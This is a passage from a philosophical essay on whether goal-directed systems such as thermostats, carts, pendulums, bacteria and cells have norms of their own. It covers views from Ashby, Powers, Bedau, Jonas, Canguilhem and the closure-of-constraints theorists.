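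A hierarchy can revise a target only in ways that its wiring already allows. The theory therefore adds reorganisation, which changes the wiring. An organism inherits reference values for its intrinsic variables, which are mostly bodily quantities similar to Ashby's essential variables. The gap between these variables and their reference values is called intrinsic error. While the error persists, a separate process makes random changes to the control systems, including what they perceive and which lower loops they act on. When the error falls, the changes slow down and the current arrangement tends to remain. For example, a hungry infant's control systems would keep changing until some of them reliably got it fed.

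This applies ultrastability to a hierarchy. As in Ashby's account, it needs something like partial independence, because random changes to a whole adult hierarchy would destroy far more than they improved.

Powers uses the idea in his preface to explain why nearly thirty years of presenting control theory had persuaded so few life scientists. He argues that a scientist's overall concept of an organism gives order to principles, which give order to methods and eventually to observations. The concept cannot change first because everything under it has to reorganise at the same time, which takes years. This is an engaging illustration but poor evidence, because supporters of any unpopular theory could offer the same explanation.

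### What two theorems prove about regulators

The systems described so far have not needed a model of the world they act on. Two results seem to contradict this, and people sometimes cite them to show that any successful controller must understand its surroundings.

In their good regulator theorem, published in 1970, Roger Conant and Ashby proved that, among the regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible, the simplest ones respond to each state of the system with one definite action. Suppose a system can be in state 0, 1 or 2, the outcome is the state plus the regulator's action, and the outcome should always be 2. The regulator must then answer 0 with 2, 1 with 1, and 2 with 0. Its actions correspond to the system's states, and this correspondence is all that "model" means in the theorem. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough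 and colleagues, 2025) restates the theorem as the stronger claim that every good regulator of a system must contain a good approximation of that system.

A card with three lines on it would satisfy the theorem, so the proof does not show that a regulator has learned about the system, can predict it, or has an internal picture to consult. It also does not show that having a model is enough to regulate a system, since a perfect model of the weather does not heat a room. Because the measure of success is predictability, a regulator that holds a room at a steady 60 °C does as well as one that holds it at 20 °C. The theorem therefore does not determine which outcome a system ought to aim for.

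Under Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham's internal model principle, from 1976, a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance or moving target if it is to bring the error to zero and keep it there despite slight changes in its own parts or the controlled process. The heating system with integral action is a simple case. A constant heat loss is a disturbance that doesn't change, and the running total also stays constant when the error is zero, so the total can supply 15 or 25 units of heat for as long as necessary.

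If the outdoor temperature falls steadily by one degree an hour, one running total can't keep the room at its target temperature. The heater's output must rise by one unit every hour, but the total grows only while there is an error. If an error of one degree raises the output by two units an hour, the room stays half a degree too cold for as long as the fall continues. A second running total, added up from the first, removes that error. The controller then contains a model of steady change, though nothing in it represents clouds, windows or winter. The principle takes the target as given, so it explains how a system can follow a changing target perfectly but not why that target is the right one.

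Alicea and colleagues argue that good regulation need not be purposeful. They attribute it to lawful relationships between the regulator and the system, and argue that much behaviour that looks purposeful is not. A deep-learning network, for example, can settle on something that resembles the intended pattern but does not match it. They also mention Daisyworld, James Lovelock's simulated planet, where no daisy has a target temperature for the planet, yet the temperature stays fairly steady because dark and pale daisies absorb and reflect sunlight and their numbers depend on the temperature. Dyke (2010) describes a related simulation, the Daisystat, in which natural selection among varied individuals replaces the Homeostat's switches, changing the connections until they produce a stable environment.

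Alicea and colleagues are right that neither theorem requires a purpose. But their argument does not count against Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, who would say that feedback toward a target already is purpose. Alicea and colleagues include a target, G, in their diagrams and measure good regulation by progress toward it. They have removed any motive or intention from the regulator. The Daisystat case is a bigger problem for the reductive view, because its planet's temperature can hold steady without a setpoint anywhere in the system.

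### Where the revisions stop

Every change of target described so far is governed by something that stays fixed. The resident turns the thermostat's dial because she feels cold, and she feels cold because her body controls its temperature. If that control system changed too, some further limit would have to govern the change. The regress has to end somewhere, and in Ashby's theory it ends at the essential variables.

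Ashby writes that the essential variables and their limits "are fixed when we have named the species". Genes shaped by natural selection supply the organism's parameters and the critical values at which they jump. If a mutation gives an animal one parameter that jumps before an essential variable passes its limit, the animal is slightly more likely to survive, and further mutations can extend the arrangement. In his *Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), quoted in Inquiry Into Inquiry's *Cybernetics • Regulation In Biological Systems • Selection 3* (2019), Ashby adds that the gene-pattern survives over the ages, not the individual. Tortoise genes, for example, grow a shell around themselves, and human genes grow a brain.

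There is a decent case for calling a limit of this kind a norm rather than just another parameter, because it can differ from both what the system does and the critical value that triggers a change. Ashby describes a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. Several times her mother smelled burning flesh and found her leaning calmly against the hot stove. The girl's skin had passed a limit that matters for survival, but nothing triggered a change in her behaviour. Control theorists can use such limits to call a trigger badly set. By the same standard, the brainstem neurons' reference is wrong because it keeps blood pressure outside the limits for survival.

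The limit also seems to matter to the animal in the weaker sense, since the animal's existence depends on staying within it. But nothing would happen to the Homeostat if its magnets stayed at 60 degrees all day, and its 45-degree limit mattered only to Ashby. Both systems are ultrastable, so ultrastability does not make a limit the system's own.

A reductionist can accept this and still call the limit a parameter. On that view, the cat differs from the Homeostat physically, because crossing the cat's limits destroys its control systems. We could give the Homeostat the same feature by adding a fuse that burns out the whole machine if a magnet stays past 45 degrees for a minute. The Homeostat would then depend on staying within its limits, but few people would say that the fuse had given it a standard of its own. A defender of internal normativity therefore has to explain what the cat has that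 the fused Homeostat lacks. The defender might say that the cat's norms come from selection, but the definition of an essential variable does not mention selection. An experimenter finds the limits by pushing the animal and seeing what happens, whatever its history.

Survival is also an odd final standard for some purposes. Ashby asks whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes. He says the question is hard to answer, and restricts his claim mainly to simpler creatures and to behaviour that does not concern the survival of the race. A hunger striker is a harder case. She lets her blood sugar fall toward a dangerous level for a cause, and we would not ordinarily say that her control systems had malfunctioned. Powers's hierarchy can describe her as having a high-level reference that overrides the one for food, but intrinsic error should then reorganise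 the high-level reference until she eats. If she holds out, a defender of the theory has to say either that reorganisation was too slow or that survival does not govern some of her targets.

The philosopher Georges Canguilhem held that organisms create new norms, which would mean that even their most basic limits can change. In Ashby's scheme, those limits stay fixed within an animal's lifetime. The animal can change nearly everything about how it stays within them, but it has no process for evaluating whether they are the right limits.

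## The view that a goal must be good for something

The philosopher Mark Bedau holds that a system's behaviour has a goal only if the goal is good for someone or something or, as he adds in a note, if an appropriate person believed or intended that it would be. His account of purpose rests on the kind of difference that exists between a cat and a Homeostat with a fuse. Both have limits that they must not cross, but only the cat seems worse off for crossing them. Bedau arrives at his view through a problem about marbles and pendulums, which arises for anyone who defines goal-directedness by behaviour alone.

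### Persistence and plasticity

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science who defended a version of the feedback view in 1977, identified two features of goal-directed behaviour. It is plastic if the system can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting positions. It is persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, to changes that could keep it from the goal. Bedau illustrates both with a simplified example of Nagel's, in which a mammal's blood stays about 90% water. When the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water and its muscles change how fast they release it, which returns the concentration to its usual level.

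Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, devised measures of both marks of goal-directedness, persistence and plasticity. They measured persistence by how much more likely than chance something was to move toward the goal after a disturbance, and plasticity by comparing its route with a direct one from various starting distances. They tried the measures on bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and on a person following a heat gradient, and concluded that both properties come in degrees and are partly independent.

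A marble in a bowl has both marks. It reaches the bottom from anywhere on the side, and it returns there if you flick it. A pendulum in a gusty room behaves similarly. These are equilibrium systems, which return to a resting state by ordinary physics, and hardly anyone thinks they have goals. The equilibrium problem is to find a condition for goal-directedness that excludes them but not kidneys or a woodpecker hunting for grubs.

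Nagel thought that if the marble counted as goal-directed, the term would apply to "well nigh all processes" and become superfluous. Bedau adds that the problem with attractors would also arise here, since a damaged kidney that held the blood at the wrong concentration would simply have a different goal.

### A spring and a motorised cart

The problem is sharpest when two systems behave identically. Suppose a cart of mass *m* rolls on a level track, and a spring and a damper (a piston that resists motion) connect it to a wall. Let x be its distance from the resting point, x′ its velocity and x″ its acceleration. The spring pulls it back with a force of *k* per unit of distance, and the damper resists with a force of *c* per unit of speed, so

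*m*x″ = −*k*x − *c*x′

Now replace the spring and damper with a battery, a motor and a position sensor. The controller has a setpoint of zero, so the error is −x. It pushes in proportion to the error, with gain P, and to the error's rate of change, with gain D. Engineers call this proportional-derivative control. If we ignore friction and delays,

*m*x″ = −Px − Dx′

When P equals *k* and D equals *c*, the two equations are the same, so two carts that start with the same position and velocity follow the same path.

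For example, let the mass be 1 kilogram, let *k* and *c* both be 4 in standard units, and release each cart from rest 10 centimetres from its mark. Both are 4.1 centimetres away after one second, 0.9 after two and 0.2 after three. A steady push of 0.2 newtons holds either cart 5 centimetres off its mark. So the test that Powers's theory suggests, pushing on a system to see what it controls, doesn't distinguish the two carts either. A hard enough shove would reveal a real motor, because its force has a limit, but that limit is hardly what gives it a goal.

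Trajectories alone therefore can't tell us which cart is goal-directed. We have to look at how each one produces its trajectory.

### Bedau's pendulums

Nagel tried to exclude equilibrium systems by requiring that a system's variables be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. He did not make clear which variables he meant, and Bedau finds a counterexample to each possible reading.

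Requiring only two independent variables, of any kind, seems too weak a test of goal-directedness. It excludes the marble and the ideal pendulum, but it admits a rubber pendulum, whose bob hangs from a rubber band that changes length with the local temperature, and a balloon pendulum, which hangs under a drifting balloon, so that gravity on the bob varies with altitude. Neither seems any more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum, and most real pendulums also meet the condition.

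Requiring two independent restoring forces does not separate the kidneys and muscles from every pendulum. The kidneys and muscles meet the requirement, and the rubber pendulum fails it because only gravity brings it back. But a steel bob swinging above a magnet also meets it, since gravity and magnetism both pull the bob to the centre. We could rule out the magnetic pendulum by requiring the two forces to be coordinated, but that would also rule out the kidneys and muscles, since each responds only to the water in the blood.

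Nagel may have meant that the disturbing forces must be independent of the restoring ones. All the pendulums fail this test, but so does any working regulator, because its response has to match the disturbance. Nagel therefore amended the condition to set aside any balance that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, whose spinning arms regulate the speed of a steam engine. If someone unhitches the governor, its arms can have any spread at any engine speed, so the balance depends on how the parts fit together. Bedau points out that the marble's balance also depends on how its parts fit together, since the marble no longer returns to the bottom if someone shatters the bowl.

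A final proposal is that the causal connection between disturbance and response must not be simple and direct. Bedau answers with an absurd machine that combines the rubber band, balloon and magnet in one pendulum, which hangs from the bob of a second pendulum in a gravity-free chamber. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the temperature of the rubber depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The connection is now very indirect, but the pendulum still has no goal.

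These examples are convincing against the idea that enough complexity produces a goal, but less so against Powers's repaired version of the feedback view, because none of the pendulums contains a comparator. Bedau says in a note that analogous conclusions apply to definitions based on internal feedback, but the pendulum examples do not establish this.

### The marble as an organ

Bedau argues that the marble and the pendulums don't have goals because their behavior lacks value. Their return to equilibrium need not benefit anyone or anything, whereas a woodpecker benefits from finding grubs and the users of a steam engine benefit from its governor. He considers benefit necessary for having a goal, but not sufficient.

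To test this, he imagines a creature with a marble-and-bowl organ. The creature keeps its balance if the marble stays at the bottom of the bowl, and balance is good for the creature. The marble rolls exactly as before, but now it has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system. Someone who uses a bowl and marble to check how stable a surface is also gives them a function.

One could object that a simple equilibrium system has a goal because it is part of a larger system, not because it provides a benefit. Bedau replies that a complex solar system can contain a simple equilibrium system without either of them having a goal. That is true, but a creature has both interests and a nervous system full of feedback loops, while a solar system has neither. The comparison therefore changes both value and control, and can't show which one matters.

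The example also concerns functions more than goals. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, observes that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. The marble organ seems to be like the antlers. It is for keeping balance, but staying upright is the creature's goal, which it could have had with a different organ.

Something can also be beneficial without being a goal. A lake that overflows at its outlet returns to the same level after heavy rain, which may be good for its fish, but the lake does not aim at their welfare. Bedau can accept this, since he claims only that benefit is necessary for a goal, not that it is sufficient. But value must then play some further role in producing goal-directed behaviour, and his diagnosis does not specify that role.

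### What the motor has and the spring lacks

On Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Joslyn distinguish holding a state by doing work from simply returning to it, without mentioning value. By this distinction, the motorised cart is goal-directed. If its battery dies, it stays wherever you leave it, while the cart on the spring still returns, using the 0.02 joules you stored in the spring by pulling the cart aside.

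Doing work is not quite enough, though. A table-tennis ball hovering in a hairdryer's airstream returns to its place after a nudge and falls when the power goes off. The hairdryer does work all the time, but nothing in it responds to where the ball is.

A separately adjustable setpoint is a better candidate. Turning a dial makes the motorised cart settle 10 centimetres further along. You could move the other cart's resting point by moving the end of the spring, but you would have to supply the energy that moves the cart. The dial supplies only a faint signal, which the controller compares with the measured position to determine how the motor uses the battery's energy.

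This combination excludes the marble, the spring and the hovering ball. It also excludes Bedau's most elaborate pendulum, in which traffic on the bridge can shift the bob's resting point but no part compares the bob's position with anything. So the equilibrium problem has a purely physical answer, although it requires looking inside the system.

Okasha reaches a similar position. He thinks attempts to define goals by behaviour have arguably failed, because a process's behaviour is compatible with many different goals. If goals are objective at all, he thinks the best hope of defining them is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to cause the process. Such a state could explain how a salmon heads for a stream that has dried up. Okasha is less sure that the idea covers a tadpole developing into a frog, since the tadpole's genes would have to represent the frog.

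Bedau could respond with the example of a motorised cart that came together by accident on a lifeless planet and keeps driving back to one spot. On his view the cart has no goal, because nobody benefits. A reductionist would say that the spot is its goal, and seems right that the cart has a target, which we could find by examining its comparator. But if the battery runs down and the cart stops short, it is hard to see what would be bad about that. Bedau's argument therefore works better as an account of norms than of targets.

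### Guidance from a surrounding field

Babcock and McShea (*Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, 2023) accept that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed, though only minimally. According to their field theory, persistence and plasticity come from a large structure that surrounds a thing and guides it wherever it strays. For example, a sea turtle finds the beach where it hatched by following the Earth's magnetic field. The sloping bank that directs rain into a lake also counts, since the structure need not be a field in the physicist's sense.

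Their best example is the dung beetle, which rolls its ball of dung in a straight line away from the pile before other beetles can steal it. Researchers found that the beetles steer by the Milky Way and become disoriented if small shields block their view of the sky. An explanation that describes only the beetle's nerves and muscles would leave out what guides it. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) make the same point about a torpedo, which follows the sound field around a ship.

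In *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, Babcock (2023) also challenges the reason for excluding the ball. We think of a falling rock as purposeless partly because we know the law of gravity, which Aristotle did not. If someone discovered an equally exact law for how microbes find food, the microbes would seem less mysterious, but they would behave as they do now. Nagel had some sympathy with this worry. In *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Suppes (2012) quotes a 1961 passage in which Nagel left open whether the line between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis.

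Babcock is right that a system does not lose its goal when we learn how it works. But we also understand how the comparator in the motorised cart works, and it still distinguishes that cart from the one with the spring. Field theory has trouble with this distinction because Babcock ties the degree of goal-directedness to the amount of persistence and plasticity, and the two carts have equal amounts.

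Degrees of goal-directedness also pose a difficulty. A marble in a bowl of syrup moves only toward the bottom and takes the most direct route, so it would score very well on Lee and McShea's measures, probably better than a wandering bacterium. Lee and McShea do not, however, use the scores to decide what counts as goal-directed. Babcock explains the marble's low rank by its limited capacity to stray and return, but that is a different property from returning reliably.

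The magnetic field does not determine the goal by itself either. Turtles from different beaches swim in the same field, so something in each turtle must specify which beach it is looking for. Similarly, a beetle that uses the stars to walk away from the dung could presumably use the same stars to walk back to it.

Field theory also provides no way to tell when a goal is wrong. Babcock and McShea describe experiments in which researchers altered the electrical state of a flatworm's body after cutting off its head and tail. The worm grew two heads, and it did so again when researchers recut it. The altered field persistently guides growth toward a two-headed worm, so we need a standard other than the field to call this an error.

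### Goals that do no good

Bedau's account supplies such a standard, since growing two heads may be bad for the worm. But many goals do no good. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton, which move up and down during the day to keep the light around them fairly constant. Wright thought this gave them a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it more likely helps them avoid predators. In a well-aerated tank with no predators and a moving lamp, the plankton would presumably still follow the light. Keeping the light constant would still look like their goal, though it would no longer benefit them.

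Bedau's qualification about belief and intention covers some such cases. A man who takes a useless medicine has a goal because he believes it will help him. A torpedo whose launch turns out to help nobody has a goal because its users expected a benefit. But plankton probably have no such beliefs, and nobody designed them. Bedau could say that their behaviour is good for them under normal conditions, a phrase he uses about the marble organ. He would then have to say what makes conditions normal, and the plankton's goal in the tank would no longer depend on any benefit they get there.

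The animal whose brainstem keeps its blood pressure dangerously high raises a related problem. We wanted to say that it has the wrong target. But if behaviour must be beneficial to have a goal, this harmful behaviour has no goal, so it can't have the wrong one. Bedau could answer that the animal's real goal is still a safe pressure. But the loop doesn't tend to return the pressure to a safe level, so he would have to base that goal on something other than what the loop now does.

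The value account combines two questions that seem better kept separate, namely which goal a system has and whether that goal is a good one for it to have. A comparator or an inner representation can determine the answer to the first, and benefit and harm can determine the answer to the second. Separating them gives up Bedau's claim that a goal must have value but keeps his insight that a target is not automatically a norm.

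### Whether "interests" explains the norm

Bedau takes "X is good for Y" to mean roughly that Y has interests of its own, which do not depend on how much anyone else values Y, and that X promotes or is part of those interests. Water is good for a plant in this sense, although the plant takes no interest in water. A whirlpool in a draining bath also needs a continual supply of water, but Bedau denies that the water is good for it, because a whirlpool has no interests.

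The Homeostat with a fuse would presumably be like the whirlpool. It depends on staying within its limits, but that is not enough to give it interests. Most people want this conclusion, but Bedau admits that explaining why plants have interests and sticks and stones do not would take a theory of value. He relies instead on how widely people share this view.

Without that theory, "interests" is mostly another name for the norm. Saying that a system has interests of its own, which things can promote or damage, just means that it meets the requirements of ownership and mattering. We would still need a way to find out which systems meet them.

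Bedau replies that biological goodness is less controversial than justice or moral rightness, and that we can investigate a plant's health empirically. We can stop watering a plant and see it wilt, but we can also shut off the water to a whirlpool and see it disappear. These experiments show what each thing depends on, but not why only the plant is worse off.

Bedau also leaves open whether interests exist independently of us. He claims that purpose and value go together. J. Baird Callicott, an environmental philosopher, holds that observers project value onto nature. Someone who agrees with Callicott could accept Bedau's account and conclude that observers project purposes too.

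The view also risks circularity, because a long tradition going back to Aristotle explains a thing's good by its natural function or end. If goals in turn depend on what is good, neither explains the other. Bedau answers that his account can be combined with other theories of value, and that even a circle of connected concepts can be informative. But two familiar alternatives, which identify a thing's good with its pleasure or with getting what it wants, would leave plants with no interests. A circle of concepts may well be informative to someone who already knows that a plant has interests, but someone facing an unfamiliar machine needs an independent test of whether it has any. Barandiaran and Rama propose one candidate by grounding norms in a system's maintenance of itself.

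## The view that norms come from a system keeping itself in existence

Barandiaran and Rama belong to a group of philosophers and biologists who think norms come from a system's need to keep itself in existence. Self-maintenance is activity by which a system produces the conditions of its own continued existence, and a system is precarious if it would fall apart once that activity stopped. A cell is precarious, unlike a stone, because its parts soon wear out and only its own activity replaces them. On this view, whatever keeps a precarious system going is right for it and whatever undermines it is wrong, regardless of what any observer thinks.

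This would give Bedau the test he lacked. We would decide whether something has interests by asking whether it has to act in order to exist. European critics of cybernetics first developed the idea, and biologists and philosophers later tried to turn it into a scientific theory.

### Jonas's pilot

Hans Jonas asked where the purpose is when someone pilots a ship. As Nahas reconstructs the argument, we readily say that the purpose is the pilot's, not that of a merged pilot and ship, even if the pilot relies on instruments and motors. A servomechanism, a feedback device that senses the ship's heading and turns the rudder, could replace the pilot. If purpose is a matter of feedback, it then seems to belong to the sensor, the motor and the connection between them, and so to the ship as a whole. Jonas thinks that the same reasoning would also spread the purpose over the whole ship when a person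 pilots it, which we know is wrong.

A cybernetician could instead say that the device has the purpose, just as the pilot did. Jonas answers that the pilot keeps the ship on course as a means to some further end, which the feedback description leaves out. If the pilot is only following orders, he works as a robot, and the further end is his commander's. We can then ask what the commander wants it for, and keep asking until we reach someone who has an end of her own.

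Powers could accept most of this, since in his hierarchy higher loops set the pilot's reference for the heading. He and Jonas disagree about the top of the hierarchy, where Jonas thinks an organism has a need and not just another reference. An organism exists only by constantly exchanging matter with its surroundings, so its first goal is to keep existing. The servomechanism, by contrast, will go on existing whether or not the ship stays on course.

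Jonas supported this claim by arguing that an observer without a body would not see the true meaning of metabolism, and that we recognise it as purposive only because we are alive ourselves. According to Sachs, Jonas based the reality of teleology on phenomenology, the study of experience from the inside, and not on scientific explanation. That makes the claim hard to test. It is also a large step from one's own hunger to the needs of an amoeba, and Jonas admitted that arguing this way amounted to "scientific high treason".

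### New norms and new structures

Canguilhem, who came to the subject from medicine, defined health as the capacity to adopt new norms when circumstances change, rather than as closeness to the average. A sick organism still has a norm, but one that tolerates less variation in its surroundings. He also held that there are illnesses because people feel sick, not because doctors tell them they are. The feedback account of the cerebellar patient explains why his hand swings as he lifts the glass. Canguilhem would also want to know how the patient learns to live with the swinging, perhaps by bracing his elbow or drinking through a straw.

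Canguilhem thought machines have nothing comparable. A maker gives a machine a rigid purpose, and people have to watch over it and repair it, but an organ can often take on a new function when another fails. He concluded that a machine has more purpose than an organism but fewer possibilities, and that there is no mechanical pathology.

His student Gilbert Simondon compared organisms with crystals. A crystal grows in a supersaturated solution, which holds more dissolved material than it can stably keep. The crystal grows only at its surface and uses up the solution it needs to keep growing. An organism also builds itself from its surroundings, but it does so throughout its interior and preserves its capacity to keep building. Simondon thought that a machine can only adjust its relation to its environment, while an organism can solve a problem by inventing new structures within itself. An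 organism therefore uses stability, and sometimes gives it up, to develop.

Nahas uses Simondon's point to criticize Ashby, who had compared an organism's essential variables to the dials on a ship. Half of the criticism doesn't seem to apply to Ashby, since his Homeostat did change its own connections. The other half does apply, because an organism makes the parts that regulate it, while the Homeostat had only the settings Ashby had wired in and could not add a fifth unit or replace a worn coil.

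### A flame and a bacterium

Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist, illustrated the contrast more simply with a candle flame, which maintains itself. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax it burns. The heat also warms the air, which rises, carrying off waste gases and drawing in oxygen. But the flame has only one way of maintaining itself, so it can't do anything different when the wax runs low.

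A bacterium can. If it is swimming toward more sugar, it mostly keeps swimming. If it is swimming toward less, it tumbles, which points it in a new direction, and then swims again. Swimming helps it in one situation and harms it in the other, and the bacterium switches accordingly. Bickhard calls this recursive self-maintenance, because the bacterium maintains its ability to maintain itself. (He also uses the switch to explain how a system could detect its own errors.)

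The distinction matters because self-maintenance alone is too broad a criterion for norms. A flame maintains itself, but as *Living systems* observes, we do not say that it consumes the wax because it seeks to preserve its existence. A thermostat switches between heating and not heating, but the switching does not keep the thermostat in existence. The bacterium both maintains itself and switches between activities, and Bickhard proposes that norms require both.

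### Closure of constraints

The most detailed version of the theory comes from a group around Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno. Its members trace the theory to Immanuel Kant, and *With Kant, Beyond Kant* reports that they often cite his idea of a natural purpose as an "organised and self-organising being". They want to explain what a part of an organism is supposed to do without mentioning a designer or an observer.

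Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, consider defining a part's function as its contribution to whatever cybernetic goal the system has. They reject this partly for Bedau's reason, that it does not distinguish organisms from equilibrium systems. They add that it does not distinguish functions from lucky accidents, and that it may count harmful behaviour as functional if the behaviour leads toward the wrong target. They instead look at how the parts of an organism keep one another in existence.

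Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, begin by distinguishing processes from constraints. A constraint affects a process but stays the same while the process lasts. For example, the cylinder of a car engine directs the expansion of burning fuel, which would otherwise spread in every direction, against a piston. The cylinder wears out over years but hardly changes during a single stroke.

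Constraints make useful work possible, and it takes work to build and repair constraints. A mechanic does the repairs on an engine. In an organism, the constraints do it for one another, and this mutual dependence is called closure. More exactly, a set of constraints is closed if each of them depends directly on at least one other in the set, and at least one other depends on it. The system still needs food and energy from outside. (The definition does not pick out individuals by itself. Two bacteria side by side also satisfy it when we put all their constraints into one set.)

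An imaginary cell has three constraints. A membrane holds the contents together. Because the membrane keeps them crowded, certain small molecules join into an assembler, which builds an enzyme. The enzyme makes fat, which repairs the membrane. So the membrane depends on the enzyme, the enzyme on the assembler, and the assembler on the membrane.

Let M, E and A be the amounts of membrane, enzyme and assembler. Suppose that each loses half its amount every hour and gains half the amount of the constraint it depends on:

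M′ = ½M + ½E

E′ = ½E + ½A

A′ = ½A + ½M

Here M′, E′ and A′ are the amounts of membrane, enzyme and assembler an hour later. If all three start at 100 units, each loses 50 and gains 50, so the cell stays as it is. Now suppose a poison destroys all the enzyme and prevents the assembler from making more.

| Hours after the poison | Enzyme | Membrane | Assembler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
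| 1 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 25 | 75 |
| 4 | 0 | 6.3 | 31.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The poison does not act on the membrane directly, but the membrane disappears, and then the assembler does too. Even if the poison wore off after that, very little would be left to build with.

### How the loop yields "supposed to"

The enzyme in this cell has many effects, including making fat, adding a little weight and giving off a little heat. Of these, only making fat helps to explain why the cell still contains any enzyme. Fat repairs the membrane, the membrane keeps the assembler together, and the assembler builds more enzyme.

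Mossio and colleagues define functions as causal relations subject to closure. A part has a function if it helps to maintain the organisation that produces it. The enzyme is therefore supposed to make fat, and warming the cell is a side effect. We can work this out from how the cell is organised now, without asking what anyone wanted or how the enzyme evolved.

The definition covers malfunction only if we loosen it slightly. A misfolded enzyme molecule makes no fat, so it contributes nothing to the loop and, strictly, has no function that it could fail to perform. To call it faulty, we have to count it as one of a kind whose other members do keep the cell going. That seems reasonable when a cell has thousands of copies of the enzyme, but less reasonable for an animal's heart, since the animal has only one.

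Mossio and Bich (2014) apply the same reasoning to the whole organism. Because the organism's constraints maintain each other, its organisation determines itself. Mossio and Bich contend that this self-determination gives teleology a basis in nature, from which norms and functions follow. On this account, the organism's goal is to go on existing.

This answers the challenge about the Homeostat with a fuse, because the cat's organs produce or repair one another and the machine's units do not. The theory also explains what is wrong with the animal whose brainstem neurons hold its blood pressure dangerously high. The pressure damages the arteries, and the neurons cannot survive without the blood that arteries bring them. The theory improves on the feedback view because the standard that the reference fails to meet comes from the animal's own organisation.

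This standard gives a less comfortable result for the two-headed flatworm. If the worm feeds and repairs itself as well as an ordinary one does, its organisation is intact and nothing has gone wrong. Canguilhem might have been content to say that the worm has found a new norm, but anyone who thinks the second head is a mistake will need another standard.

### Storms, sticks and pilot lights

Critics say that closure is too easy to achieve, and their usual example is a flame. Mossio and colleagues exclude flames by requiring that the system be differentiated, with distinct structures that make distinct contributions. Neither a flame nor the whirlpool in a draining bath has such structures.

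Storms are harder to exclude. Mossio and colleagues mention hurricanes as a problem for a rival theory, which assigns functions to the parts of any hierarchically organised system. But hurricanes may also be a problem for closure, because a hurricane's eyewall and its spiralling inflow of warm air depend on each other. One could answer that these are patterns in the moving air, not separate structures that direct it. This may be right, but then excluding storms depends on how we decide to divide up the air. Mossio and Bich also exclude the weather cycle, because they think it does not exist as a coherent unity. This is plausible, though "coherent unity" is close to what closure was meant to explain.

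The pilot light in an older gas water heater is a better test, because its parts are clearly distinct. A small flame heats a thermocouple, a device that turns heat into an electric current. The current holds a gas valve open, and the gas feeds the flame. If a draught blows the flame out, the current stops and the valve closes. The flame, the current and the open valve depend on one another, yet few people would say the flame is right to burn or has anything at stake.

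A defender can point out that the loop keeps the valve open but does not keep it in existence, since the thermocouple and the valve both survive when the flame goes out. A similar reply works for an old example that Nahas mentions, a stick held in place in a river by the backwash it creates. The backwash explains why the stick is here and not downstream, but not why there is a stick. So closure has to mean that the constraints produce or repair one another, not just that they hold one another in some state. This reading excludes most of the simple cases that people bring against the theory. It would admit a machine whose parts rebuilt one another, but I see no reason for a defender to regret that.

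### From alive or dead to better and worse

Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, two Chilean biologists, described living things as self-producing systems in the early 1970s. They called this self-production autopoiesis, and defined an autopoietic system as a network of processes that continually regenerates itself and its boundary. They argued that talk of purpose is dispensable, since it belongs to the observer's description and plays no part in how the system works. Varela changed his mind near the end of his life, after reading Jonas.

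Di Paolo argued in 2005 that self-production is not enough for norms of the kind Varela wanted, because it distinguishes only between being alive and dead. Suppose two bacteria each have 20 units of stored energy, use 2 units an hour and die when the store is empty. One is in a patch of water that supplies 1 unit an hour, and the other is in a patch that supplies 3. Both are producing themselves, so by that standard both are doing equally well, even though the first will die in 20 hours.

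Di Paolo's remedy is adaptivity. An adaptive system can detect whether its present course leads toward the limits of survival, and can turn away from them. If the first bacterium tumbles because its store is falling, the poor patch is worse for it than the rich one well before it dies. A living thing can then be tired or ill, not just alive or dead.

The trend may be bad for the bacterium even if the bacterium doesn't register it. An undetected tumour makes a person worse off even before anything in her responds to it. Di Paolo could reply that she is generally an adaptive system, and that her standards also cover dangers she misses. That seems right, but then the standard is how close she is to death, and adaptivity explains how she can act on it.

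A reductionist will also notice that adaptivity is a feedback loop that responds to rates of change, as the motorised cart's controller does. It differs in where the limit comes from. Barandiaran and Moreno explicitly require teleology to be intrinsic, so the norms that regulation serves must arise from the organism's own metabolism, not from a designer's list of variables to keep within bounds. They also require a regulating part that is partly independent of the metabolism it regulates. Researchers have since simulated simple agents along these lines.

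In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) distinguish autonomy, goal-directedness, agency and open-endedness, which this literature tends to conflate. They write that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave stably, but the norms that govern their persistence have different origins. They define autonomy as a system's regeneration of its own constraints, and goal-directedness as maintenance biased toward staying viable. Agency also requires anticipation, so that the system changes how it interacts with its environment in light of possible futures. Open-endedness is the capacity to rebuild even the norms that define viability, which is close to Canguilhem's idea.

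The separation is useful because it lets a system be autonomous without being an agent. But goals remain tied to survival, because López-Díaz and Gershenson define goal-directedness by viability. By that definition, a torpedo is not goal-directed, although it has a target in the ordinary cybernetic sense. The definition is also hard to apply to the many animals that pursue goals that kill them.

### Salmon, bees and smokers

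Salmon exhaust themselves swimming upriver to spawn, and many die. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually leaves her barbed sting in its skin and dies of the injury. These behaviours do not look like malfunctions, but it is hard to see what else they could be if the only goal is to go on existing. Nahas adds that people smoke, which harms them, and whistle, which does not affect their survival.

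Defenders of the theory can reply that the action serves survival indirectly, or that it serves the survival of something larger. Play may teach a young animal skills it will need later. The bee's death may save the colony, and parents and offspring may together form a self-maintaining system that lasts for many generations.

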